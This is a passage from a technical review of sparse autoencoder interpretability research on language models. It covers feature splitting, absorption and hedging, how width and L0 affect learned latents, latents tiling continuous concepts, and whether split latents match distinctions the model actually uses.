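Spelling lets researchers count the cases a latent misses, because they know exactly which tokens start with S. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to give a token's first letter. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations and compared it with latents from Gemma Scope SAEs.

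To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a second classifier that could use only the $k$ most useful latents. If allowing one more latent raised its F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted a split. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. One SAE with about 16,000 latents has separate latents for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and with a capital "L", and a classifier that uses both is much better than one that uses either alone. They don't consider such a split a problem, because both latents are easy to identify.

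They measured absorption on tokens that the full probe classified correctly but on which all $k$ latents were inactive. For each token, they estimated how much each latent affected the model's preference for the correct letter. They counted the token as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

One SAE has a latent that is active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's cosine with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds about as much of the S direction. Removing the S component from the "short" latent's direction left it with no significant effect on the spelling.

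Absorption was more common in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000, and in SAEs with a lower L0. This is what we would expect from the dog example, since a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can fire in place of general ones. Chanin and colleagues think they probably undercounted absorption, because their measure ignores cases where several latents absorb a feature together or the general latent stays weakly active. The measure also can't be used in the later layers, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

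Whether a specific concept counts as split or absorbed depends on how common it is. Suppose a latent for one letter has no false alarms and finds 60% of the tokens, for an F1 of 0.75. A specific latent that covers another 5% of the tokens raises F1 to 0.788, which counts as a split because the gain exceeds the threshold of 0.03. One that covers another 3% raises it to only 0.773, so its tokens can count as absorbed. *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes a hierarchical design, still uses these definitions and the same threshold, and also requires an F1 above 0.4 before treating a latent as representing a first letter.

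### Blended parents in narrow dictionaries

If the narrow dictionary has no labrador latent, its dog latent should be a mixture, not the clean representation of "dog" it has been so far. Dorrell derived a similar condition for concepts that a dictionary leaves out. Under that condition, an optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are at right angles.

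Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this mixing "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*. In their simplest experiment, they trained an SAE with a single latent on two orthogonal concepts, a general one present on 25% of inputs and a specific one present on a fifth of those. The latent's cosine with the specific concept was about a quarter of its cosine with the general one.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. If a fifth of dogs are labradors, the single direction with the smallest squared error, ignoring the constant vector, is proportional to $\mathbf{u}+0.24\,\mathbf{v}$. It reduces the average error on dogs from 0.20 to 0.15, because it describes labradors better and other dogs only slightly worse. If three-quarters of dogs are labradors, the best direction is about $\mathbf{u}+0.85\,\mathbf{v}$, and its cosine with the pure dog direction is only 0.76. A stronger sparsity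 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixing doesn't make the latent active on any additional inputs.

A narrow GPT-2 SAE has a weekday latent whose direction is close to the average of the directions for individual days. If the seven days are equally common and their directions are equally similar to one another, that average minimizes the squared error for a single latent. The weekday latent's direction is therefore not evidence that the model represents "weekday" separately from the days. Some parent latents in a family graph may likewise represent a mixture of specific concepts, even though they look like general concepts that split as the dictionary grows.

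Hedging can also occur without nesting. When two concepts merely tended to occur together, the single latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When they tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second concept, even under a stronger penalty. With enough latents, the SAE learned both pairs correctly.

To look for hedging in Gemma 2, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the original and the enlarged version. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along the directions of the new ones. The researchers measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. The difference was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tested. In a separate experiment, they added a single latent,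 which turned out to represent stylesheet links in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. The dog latent contains too much of the labrador direction in a narrow dictionary, while its encoder subtracts that direction in a wide one. Training a dictionary to hold several levels of detail doesn't avoid hedging, because its smallest level is a narrow SAE.

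### When L0 is too low

An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if it can't activate enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with inputs generated from five orthogonal concepts, two of them present on average. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 (average number of active latents) of 2 learned all five concepts correctly. When another SAE started from the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each mixed in some of the first concept. When the correlations were negative, they mixed in a negative amount of it.

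A larger test shows why training leads there. It used 50 concepts, with 11 present on average, and an SAE limited to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE learned the wrong dictionary but had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 true directions at the same L0. A lower reconstruction error at a given L0 therefore doesn't mean that an SAE has found the right concepts. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, although many latents remained correct.

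Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. This is less certain than the toy results, because they had to estimate the right L0 indirectly. Keeping L0 fixed while increasing width makes for a cleaner comparison, but if they are right, it could leave mixed latents at every width.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

The arguments about nested concepts describe the dictionary with the lowest loss, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this on a larger artificial problem, following an experiment that Lionel Levine proposed in a research agenda. The agenda includes a proof that for two nested concepts, the optimal dictionary has one latent for the general concept and one for the two combined, as in the dog example. The experiment varies the fraction of nested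 pairs, the sparsity penalty and the width to see how the outcome changes.

The data had 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs, some or all of which were nested. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, 20 for each of ten combinations of settings. An SAE counted as a recovery if every concept had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if it was very close to a mixture of two concepts but not close to either one. None of the 200 SAEs showed a recovery or a merge, even when every pair was nested. Plascencia then used a faster training method to train another 3,300 SAEs covering all 165 combinations of settings, and again found no recoveries or merges.

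The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with latents whose directions mostly did not match any concept. Depending on the settings, the median cosine between a concept and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Doubling the length of training at one setting hardly changed it, and the fraction of nested pairs had little effect. Increasing the width from 256 to 512 latents had more effect, raising the share of concepts with their own latent from 0.1% to 3.6%. Splits, as defined in the experiment, appeared only in SAEs with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs under the original training method. Each split was two latents with nearly the same direction as one concept, so these were duplicates, not feature splitting in the usual sense.

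So a proof about the optimum doesn't necessarily describe trained SAEs. But these results are weak evidence against absorption in language models. Each input had up to eight concepts present on average, in only 64 dimensions, and the trained SAEs had between 23% and 48% of their latents active, compared with less than 5% at every width in the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues. With so many latents active, the pressure to replace two active latents with one may have had little effect.

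Nesting also made the specific concepts 32 times rarer in this experiment, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of rarity. Plascencia proposes running a version that keeps frequency fixed and testing other SAE designs. The faster method trains 20 SAEs in under ten minutes, so these tests should be quick. TopK SAEs would be a sensible place to start because their L0 can be set to the true number of concepts.

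## How far splitting can go as width grows without limit

In all the examples so far, the SAE has had far fewer latents than inputs. A commenter under *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till's post on composite latents, described how, with unlimited latents and training data, an SAE could have a separate latent for every activation vector. Each latent's decoder direction would point at its own vector, so the SAE could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent. The commenter called this maximal feature splitting and thought it obviously undesirable, because such a dictionary discards all the structure in the data. Unlike a latent for dogs, which is active on many inputs that have something in common, a latent for a single input gives no information about how that input relates to any other.

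The commenter didn't conclude that SAEs are useless. Reconstruction and sparsity only approximate what researchers want, but optimizing them seems to work reasonably well at practical widths. The commenter also suspected that too much splitting does less harm than too little, since a researcher can still trace a computation through a concept that the SAE has split.

### One latent for each ray

Dorrell derived a precise version of this limit for the L1 loss. Like the condition on nested concepts, the derivation omits the encoder. Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$ times L1, so a threshold of $\lambda$ in that paper is $\lambda/2$ in this report's notation.

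The argument for a "blue square" latent applies to any input that activates two latents with different directions. A new latent pointing along the sum of their contributions could add the same vector with a lower L1 penalty, so with enough latents, no input needs more than one active latent.

If only one latent is active on an input, the best direction for that latent points from the SAE's constant vector $\mathbf{b}$ towards the input. For an input at distance $r$ from $\mathbf{b}$, the latent's best activation is $r-\lambda/2$. This leaves a residual (the part of the input missing from the reconstruction) of length $\lambda/2$, however many latents the SAE has. If the input is closer to $\mathbf{b}$ than $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero, so all latents stay inactive.

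Inputs on the same ray from $\mathbf{b}$ can share a latent without raising the loss, since only their activations have to differ. The narrowest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore has one latent for each ray containing an input further than $\lambda/2$ from $\mathbf{b}$. The best $\mathbf{b}$ depends on the data. For a very small penalty, it is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs.

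This number of latents can be small. If the data vary only along a line, at most two rays leave any point on it, so two latents with opposite directions are enough. Dorrell uses this to explain why SAEs for Gemma 2 learn pairs of very frequently active latents with opposite directions. In another test, Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm.

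A language model's activation vectors are much more varied. Two tokens in different contexts will almost never give vectors in exactly the same direction from $\mathbf{b}$, so there should be nearly as many rays as vectors. Dorrell therefore concludes that splitting continues forever, whereas Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return the model's own features.

### When another latent stops helping

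To find out whether a given dictionary is already wide enough, suppose we add a latent that is active on a single input, with activation $\varepsilon$ and a direction $\mathbf{d}$. If the current residual on that input is $\mathbf{r}$, the loss on it changes by

$$\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d})+\lambda\varepsilon$$

The best choice of $\mathbf{d}$ points along $\mathbf{r}$. The change can then be negative only if $\mathbf{r}$ is longer than $\lambda/2$, and the largest possible saving is $(\|\mathbf{r}\|-\lambda/2)^2$. If no input has a residual longer than this, a new latent can't help on any input, and so it can't help on several inputs together. Dorrell's stopping condition is therefore

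$$\max_{\mathbf{x}}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2\le\lambda/2$$

This calculation holds the existing latents fixed, and changing all of them at once might still lower the loss. Dorrell rules this out for a dictionary that is already at a local optimum. For $N$ inputs, the loss can be written as a convex function of an $N\times N$ table of dot products between the inputs' lists of activations, so any local minimum is also a global one. Limiting the number of latents breaks the convexity, but the limit has no effect once it reaches $N(N+1)/2$. That is 500,500 latents for a thousand inputs, and about $3\times10^{19}$ for the 8 billion tokens used to train many of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

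No one will train a dictionary that wide, but the result also applies to narrower ones. Adding latents that are never active (dead latents) to a narrow dictionary doesn't change its loss. If the narrow dictionary is at a local optimum and meets the stopping condition, it remains a local optimum after enough dead latents are added to make the problem convex, so it must also be the global optimum.

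The condition fails if any input activates two latents with different directions. When an input's activations are optimal, the residual's component along each active latent's direction is exactly $\lambda/2$. The residual can't be parallel to two different directions, so its length must exceed $\lambda/2$. With $k$ active latents at right angles to one another, its length is at least $\sqrt{k}$ times that limit, or 6.6 times for an L0 of 44, as in the wider GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues.

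Dorrell's measurements on a GPT-2 Small SAE with 24,576 latents suggest that this describes trained SAEs fairly well. The training settings imply a typical $\lambda/2$ of 2.32, and the median length of the residual along an active latent's direction was 2.38. The whole residual was much longer. The penalty in this SAE scales with the input's size, so $\lambda/2$ is about 3% of the input's distance from the average activation vector. The SAE left 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical residual was about 37% of that distance, or twelve times the limit of $\lambda/2$. By this measure, the SAE is far too narrow for splitting to stop.

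But the condition covers every input, however rare, so it determines only whether further splitting can still lower the loss, not by how much. A latent for one input in a billion lowers the average loss by almost nothing.

### What a real encoder can do

An actual SAE has to compute all its activations with one matrix and a ReLU. Dorrell shows that the wide problem is still convex with this restriction, but the solution with one latent per ray may no longer be possible. A plain encoder can produce the ideal activations if all the decoder directions are at right angles, which allows at most as many latents as the activation vector has entries. It can also produce them if no two directions have a positive cosine similarity, which allows at most twice as many, or 1,536 for GPT-2 Small. Neither case covers split latents, which typically have positive cosines with their siblings. Encoders that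 let active latents suppress their neighbours over several steps can reach the ideal activations, but ordinary SAEs don't use such encoders.

Till made a related objection to the thought experiment, that an SAE with a single encoding layer couldn't keep a latent from activating on inputs in nearby directions unless all inputs had the same magnitude. If every input has length 1, a ReLU latent's flat boundary can cut off an arbitrarily narrow range of directions. Suppose instead that the inputs lie in a plane and some have length 2. A latent that activates on an input of length 1 then also activates on inputs of length 2 across at least 120 degrees of directions. So however many latents cover the inputs of length 1, an input of length 2 activates at least a third of them, averaged over all directions in the plane.

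Till's objection is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary SAE could reach one active latent per input, because the concepts in a real activation vector vary in strength. Even so, the SAE might keep splitting latents at every width, with more and more of them overlapping.

### A quantity that varies around a circle

Some quantities that a model might represent, such as the time of day, have no natural smallest pieces. Suppose a model represents such a quantity by a point on a circle of radius 1, centred on $\mathbf{b}$, and an SAE has $n$ latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. An input that coincides with one of these directions needs only one latent. An input midway between two neighbours needs both of them, and reconstructing it exactly takes a total activation of

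$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}$$

instead of 1. This is the L1 cost of not having a latent that points exactly at the input. It falls quickly as latents are added:

| Latents on the circle | Extra L1 midway between neighbours | Average extra L1 | Frequency ratio at which doubling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.2% | 5.5% | 900 |
| 16 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 7,700 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 63,000 |

The last column compares doubling the number of latents on the circle with giving the added latents to rare concepts that don't yet have one. It assumes ideal activations, a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.2, and rare concepts with a strength of 1 at right angles to everything else. Going from 16 latents to 32 is the better use only if the circular quantity occurs at least 7,700 times as often as each rare concept.

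Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the excess loss to about a quarter and adds twice as many latents as the previous doubling, so the reduction in loss per new latent falls by a factor of about eight. It never reaches zero, because the residual midway between neighbouring latents is $(\lambda/2)/\cos(\pi/n)$, which for every finite $n$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, the threshold above which a new latent lowers the loss. Most inputs also activate two latents at any width, so L0 hardly improves even as L1 approaches its minimum.

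If a TopK SAE can use two active latents for the circular quantity, four latents at right angles can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly, and further splitting has no benefit because there is no L1 penalty. If only one of its $k$ active latents is available for that quantity, the squared error falls to about a quarter each time the number of latents on the circle doubles, so the benefit of splitting shrinks at the same rate as under the L1 penalty.

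### How many latents continuous concepts take

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. In the SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent was active on one arc of the circle, overlapping the arcs of its neighbours. The loss fell until there were dozens of latents and then levelled off, roughly in line with the table above.

Whether this matters for other concepts depends on how quickly concepts become rarer and how quickly extra latents reduce a concept's loss. In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving $n$ latents to a concept leaves a loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the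 share of latents that represent new concepts tends towards zero.

For the circle, the extra loss falls as $1/n^2$, so $\beta$ is 2. This is far above the 0.5 that Michaud and colleagues used for $\alpha$ in their simulations, so circles alone shouldn't take up much of a wide dictionary. Concepts that can vary in more ways are more of a concern. If a concept can vary in $D$ independent ways, neighbouring latents are about $n^{-1/D}$ apart, and the extra loss is roughly proportional to the square of that distance, so $\beta$ is about $2/D$. Halving the extra loss takes 1.4 times as many latents for a circle, but 32 times as many when $D$ is 10. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and every concept had $D = 10$, a dictionary ten times as wide would find only about 6.3 times as many concepts. This rough argument agrees with Michaud and colleagues' finding that some shapes can use many thousands of latents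 before the loss stops falling.

Michaud and colleagues are optimistic mainly because adding latents soon stopped helping in tests where the artificial concepts also varied in strength. The inputs in those tests had lengths between 0.5 and 2, and the geometry behind Till's objection may explain the result. In the plane, a latent that covers the shortest inputs must be active on at least 151 degrees of the directions at the longest, so it can't cover only a narrow arc. If concepts in real models vary in strength like this, they may not use up many latents. Michaud and colleagues couldn't settle this because they knew neither the true frequencies of concepts nor their shapes. They suggested that large groups of latents with decoder directions almost identical to their neighbours' would be a sign that concepts are using up many latents.

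### Weekdays and line lengths

Researchers have found this kind of tiling in trained language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines concepts whose activation vectors lie on a curve or surface, called a manifold. For the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle, it maps which latent is most active at each point on the manifold and finds that each latent responds to its own region. The shapes of the regions depend on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs divide the space by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty divide it with straight boundaries. This is evidence that some of the borders between split latents come from the method, even when the curve itself comes from the model.

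Weekdays also show that the splitting of a cycle can stop. If the model represented each day as exactly one point, there would be seven rays, and adding an eighth latent would not help. Further splitting needs some variation within a day, such as different vectors for Tuesday in a calendar and Tuesday in a novel.

A character count can take many values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues searched a dictionary of 10 million latents for ones whose activity changed smoothly with this count. The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works on several layers at once.

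Ten latents together cover character counts from 1 to 150. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. The model's average activation vectors for the 150 counts lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time. The sum of their contributions follows the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near the latents' own directions, as expected when a few straight pieces approximate a curve.

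So a dictionary with 10 million latents uses only ten to cover 150 values. The model's precision may be part of the reason. When Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count from the model's activations, the typical error was about five characters, so latents for single counts would mostly be dividing noise. The falling reward in the table above may be another reason. We can't tell which matters more from one dictionary, but the ten latents also appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, where some split by the line width of the text. These splits look more like the composites of colour and shape than like a finer division of the count.

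Gurnee and colleagues think that the ten latents and the curve are both valid descriptions of the same thing. They also found that dictionaries break the model into many small pieces, which makes its computations harder to follow, and that describing the curve directly reduces this problem. But to describe the curve, they already had to know that the model was counting characters, so the method is harder to apply to a concept that no one knows how to measure.

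T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found SAE latents whose activity rises and falls with position in the line. Automatically generated labels often missed these latents' role in counting, so someone relying on the labels could think the latents were unrelated when they actually divide one quantity between them.

### A count that stops growing

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a case in which a count of latents does not rise with width, though we might expect it to if splitting always brings some reward. They compared the question of whether the count rises to measuring a coastline, which seems to get longer as the ruler gets shorter. Their test networks had 64 neurons and learned three tasks, each to decide whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. These tasks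 limit how many meaningful concepts the networks could need. The researchers trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on these networks and varied the penalty weight from 0.01 to 10.

They did not count latents directly. Their measure takes each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and computes

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

which they call the number of effective features. Ten equally used latents give an $F$ of 10, while latents that are rarely or weakly active add little. In one dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active but $F$ was 5,600.

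With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the SAEs grew wider. With a weight of 0.01, $F$ kept growing across all the widths, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to the SAE splitting single concepts into spurious parts. A weight of 10 suppressed the latents entirely. They conclude that, with a suitable penalty, $F$ reflects the structure of the network and not the size of the dictionary.

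The stopping condition helps to explain this, but only because these SAEs are tied. In a tied SAE, a new latent can't turn off an old one the way a composite does in an ordinary SAE. It can only add what the reconstruction is missing, which lowers the loss only if the missing part is longer than $\lambda/2$. At a penalty weight of 0.1, adding a latent for a missing part shorter than 0.05 doesn't lower the loss, but at 0.01 the limit is 0.005. An SAE with the weaker penalty can therefore lower its loss by adding latents for small variations that the other SAEs leave out. At 10, the limit is 5, and an activation vector shorter than that activates no latents.

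Checking this explanation would require the lengths of the residuals, which Bereska and colleagues did not report. The plateau also covers only widths up to 1,024 latents, in very small networks, and many rarely active latents could appear without raising $F$ much.

A stronger penalty probably would not limit splitting in the same way in SAEs with separate encoder and decoder matrices. It would still reduce the benefit of representing small residuals, but replacing two active latents with one would also lower the loss by more. For the blue square, this replacement lowers the loss by about 0.056 at a penalty weight of 0.1 and 0.107 at 0.2. Raising the penalty could therefore reduce one kind of splitting while encouraging another.

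## Whether split latents match distinctions the model uses

An SAE's loss can fall when a latent splits even if the model doesn't use the finer distinction. Evidence that the model does use it must come from elsewhere, mainly from the model's predictions. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what a split latent represents, and the accounts differ on what changing the latent should do.

### Three accounts of a split latent

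Bricken and colleagues think that the model has many very specific features, which a narrow dictionary summarizes. In their view, the model represents "the" in topology and "the" in physics separately, and the two directions are close because they have similar effects. For example, features for full stops in different contexts would all predict a token that begins with a space and a capital letter, so they would need to produce similar activity in the neurons. If this is right, sibling latents should share most of their effects on the next token and differ in the predictions specific to each context.

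According to Till, the latent for "the" in topology texts is the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for topology, and the model does not represent the pair separately. If so, the same topology direction should appear in latents for other words in topology texts, and adding it should change the model's predictions in much the same way for each word.

A model might also represent several levels of a hierarchy at once. A labrador would then produce a direction for "dog" plus a direction that separates labradors from other dogs. This resembles Till's account, except that the labrador direction never occurs without the dog direction, whereas topology can occur without "the". Changing the dog direction should make dog words more or less likely without favouring any breed, and changing the labrador direction should favour labradors over other breeds or the reverse.

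All three accounts predict that sibling latents have similar decoder directions, so cosine similarity can't show which account is right. Different accounts could also be right for different latents.

### What the "the" latents predict

Bricken and colleagues' evidence comes from the words that the "the" latents make more likely. Their general latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In a wider dictionary, the latent for "the" in machine learning texts promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

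The SAE's training doesn't use the next token, so these matches show that the model treats "the" in topology differently from "the" in physics. The pattern also holds beyond the chosen examples. Claude read explanations of latents, written using only the inputs that activate them, and judged whether a given token was among those the latent promotes most. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

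However, these predictions don't favour specific features over composites. A one-layer transformer converts the layer's activations into logits by multiplying them by fixed matrices, apart from a final normalization. If $M$ stands for the product of those matrices, the logit weights of a composite direction are

$$M(\mathbf{d}_{\text{the}}+\mathbf{d}_{\text{topology}})=M\mathbf{d}_{\text{the}}+M\mathbf{d}_{\text{topology}}$$

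The "the" part favours nouns and the topology part favours topology words, so together they favour "quotient" and "subgroup". A separate feature for the pair would favour the same words. To tell whether the split latent is a separate feature or the sum of its parts, a researcher would have to find words that the latent favours and the sum doesn't.

The same list might appear without an SAE. If someone averaged the model's activations on "the" across topology texts and subtracted the average for all text, the resulting direction might favour topological nouns. This would show that the model represents the topic, but not that "the in topology" is a unit of its computation.

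### A transformer with shuffled weights

Text itself falls into topics, so an SAE might find sensible splits even in the activations of a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues used a randomized transformer as a control, which tests this possibility. They made it by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the overall distribution of the weights but destroys the structure learned in training.

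The SAE trained on this network had many single-token latents. It also had latents that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognizable context, such as computer code or LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics). The researchers could not find sensible interpretations for these latents. They concluded that learning gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

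This supports the idea that splits such as the one between letters and digits in base64 reflect something the model learned, though the conclusion depends on people's interpretations of the latents. The control also shows that an SAE will split code into pieces even when the network has learned nothing about code. A split is therefore evidence of a learned distinction only if the pieces have a meaning or an effect that arbitrary pieces would lack.

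The comparison would be more relevant to splitting if it covered several widths. Researchers could train narrow and wide SAEs on both networks, then compare how often latents split and how often a reader who doesn't know which network the child latents came from can describe them.

### Several levels at once in the output layer

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what a hierarchy should look like at a model's output. There, the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token, called its unembedding. If we add a vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ to the context vector, the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" change by a factor of

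$$\exp\big(\boldsymbol{\ell}\cdot(\mathbf{g}_{\text{dog}}-\mathbf{g}_{\text{sparrow}})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ stands for an unembedding. Park and colleagues require that a vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. The exponent must then be zero for any two animal words, so all of them have the same dot product with the animal vector. It follows that the mammal vector is the animal vector plus an offset at right angles to it:

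$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}}=\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}+\mathbf{o}_{\text{mammal}},\qquad \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\cdot\mathbf{o}_{\text{mammal}}=0$$

The dog and labrador directions in the earlier example of absorption have this arrangement. If it is common in models, an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty would often split or absorb the general concept even though the model represents both the general and the specific concept.

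To test the theory, Park and colleagues took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's original Gemma 2B model. They estimated a vector for each category from some of its words and scaled the scores so that words in the category should score near 1 and other words near 0. Held-out words from most of the noun categories scored near 1, and random words scored near 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembeddings. They found largely similar results in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

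The right angles are much weaker evidence than the held-out words. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, describes running the published code on deliberately bad categories. One list contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and it produced much the same geometry as the animals. The same was true of the animal categories when the unembedding matrix was random and untrained. Words for joy were spread around zero on the axis for sadness, although we would expect opposites to have negative values.

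This happens because Park and colleagues first rescale the unembeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, which pushes them towards being orthogonal to each other. If each vector had as many entries as there are tokens, they would be exactly orthogonal. In that case, if the tokens a, b and c form an invented category whose vector is the average of their unembeddings, the difference between a's vector and the category's vector is orthogonal to the category's vector, whatever the three tokens mean. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than the vectors have entries, but random vectors with about 2,000 entries are still nearly orthogonal, with typical cosines of about 0.02.

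Under the same response, a commenter pointed out that the word list for "animal" includes all the mammals. Mammal words would therefore end up on the expected side of the plot no matter what the model had learned.

The held-out words suggest that the output layer represents general categories as well as specific words, while the right angles add little evidence for this. The evidence also comes only from the output layer, but researchers usually train SAEs on earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method can't handle concepts that take several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player, and studies hierarchies in the intermediate layers instead. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to patterns in which words occur together. If that is right,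 a model could show the geometry without using the hierarchy in its computations.

### An SAE trained on decoder directions

Leask and colleagues looked for composites by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first one. Their data were the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and rebuilds each direction from about four of them on average:

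$$\mathbf{d}_i\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_{j} g_{ij}\,\mathbf{m}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $\mathbf{m}_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $g_{ij}$ is that meta-latent's activation on $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. If a latent for blue squares is a composite, the meta-SAE should reconstruct its decoder direction from a meta-latent for blue and another for squares. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar procedure to compute the composition rate in their evaluation of OrtSAE.

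The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, list the meta-latents active on its direction, along with the latents closest to it in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents:

| Meta-latent | Activation on the Einstein direction | Similar latent among the six closest in the 3,072-latent SAE | Its cosine with the Einstein direction |
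|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany and Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | None | |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | None | |

The other two of the six closest latents are one for economics, mathematics or physics and one for organizations such as Wikileaks and Airbnb. Bart and colleagues note that the physics in the decomposition concerns electricity and energy, while Einstein worked mainly on relativity and quantum mechanics, which are rarer subjects.

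To test the decompositions more widely, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini explain each SAE latent from texts that activate it, and then explain each meta-latent from the SAE latents it helps to rebuild. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of the meta-latents active on one SAE latent and had it choose which of five SAE latents they described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents from the same dictionary, so recognizing the general topic would often have been enough. A harder test would use latents for other scientists as the wrong options for the Einstein latent.

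The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector with 768 entries, so the decoder directions clearly share a lot of structure. But they should on any of the accounts. For example, if the model had tight clusters of specific features, a meta-latent pointing at the centre of each cluster would explain much of the variance, and the SAE has about 21 latents for every meta-latent.

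The overlap between meta-latents and latents in narrower SAEs also doesn't show that the model uses the meta-latents. Many meta-latents have a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 in the SAE with 3,072 latents but none in the one with 49,152. Leask and colleagues also replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in wide SAEs are compositions of latents in narrow ones. But a narrow SAE and a meta-SAE both represent a large variety with a few thousand directions, so they would probably learn similar directions even if the model had no use for them.

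The strongest evidence for composites is that latents from different families can share parts. A latent for a German politician and one for Einstein could share the German part while differing in everything else, which we wouldn't expect if latents formed separate clusters. But the set of shared parts depends on the method. Bart and colleagues linked two SAE latents whenever they had a meta-latent in common. They then linked latents that were close to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE, choosing the threshold so that both sets of links had the same size. Only 28.92% of the links were in both sets. If the model had one definite set of parts that both methods found, we would expect much more agreement.

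### What the decomposition leaves out

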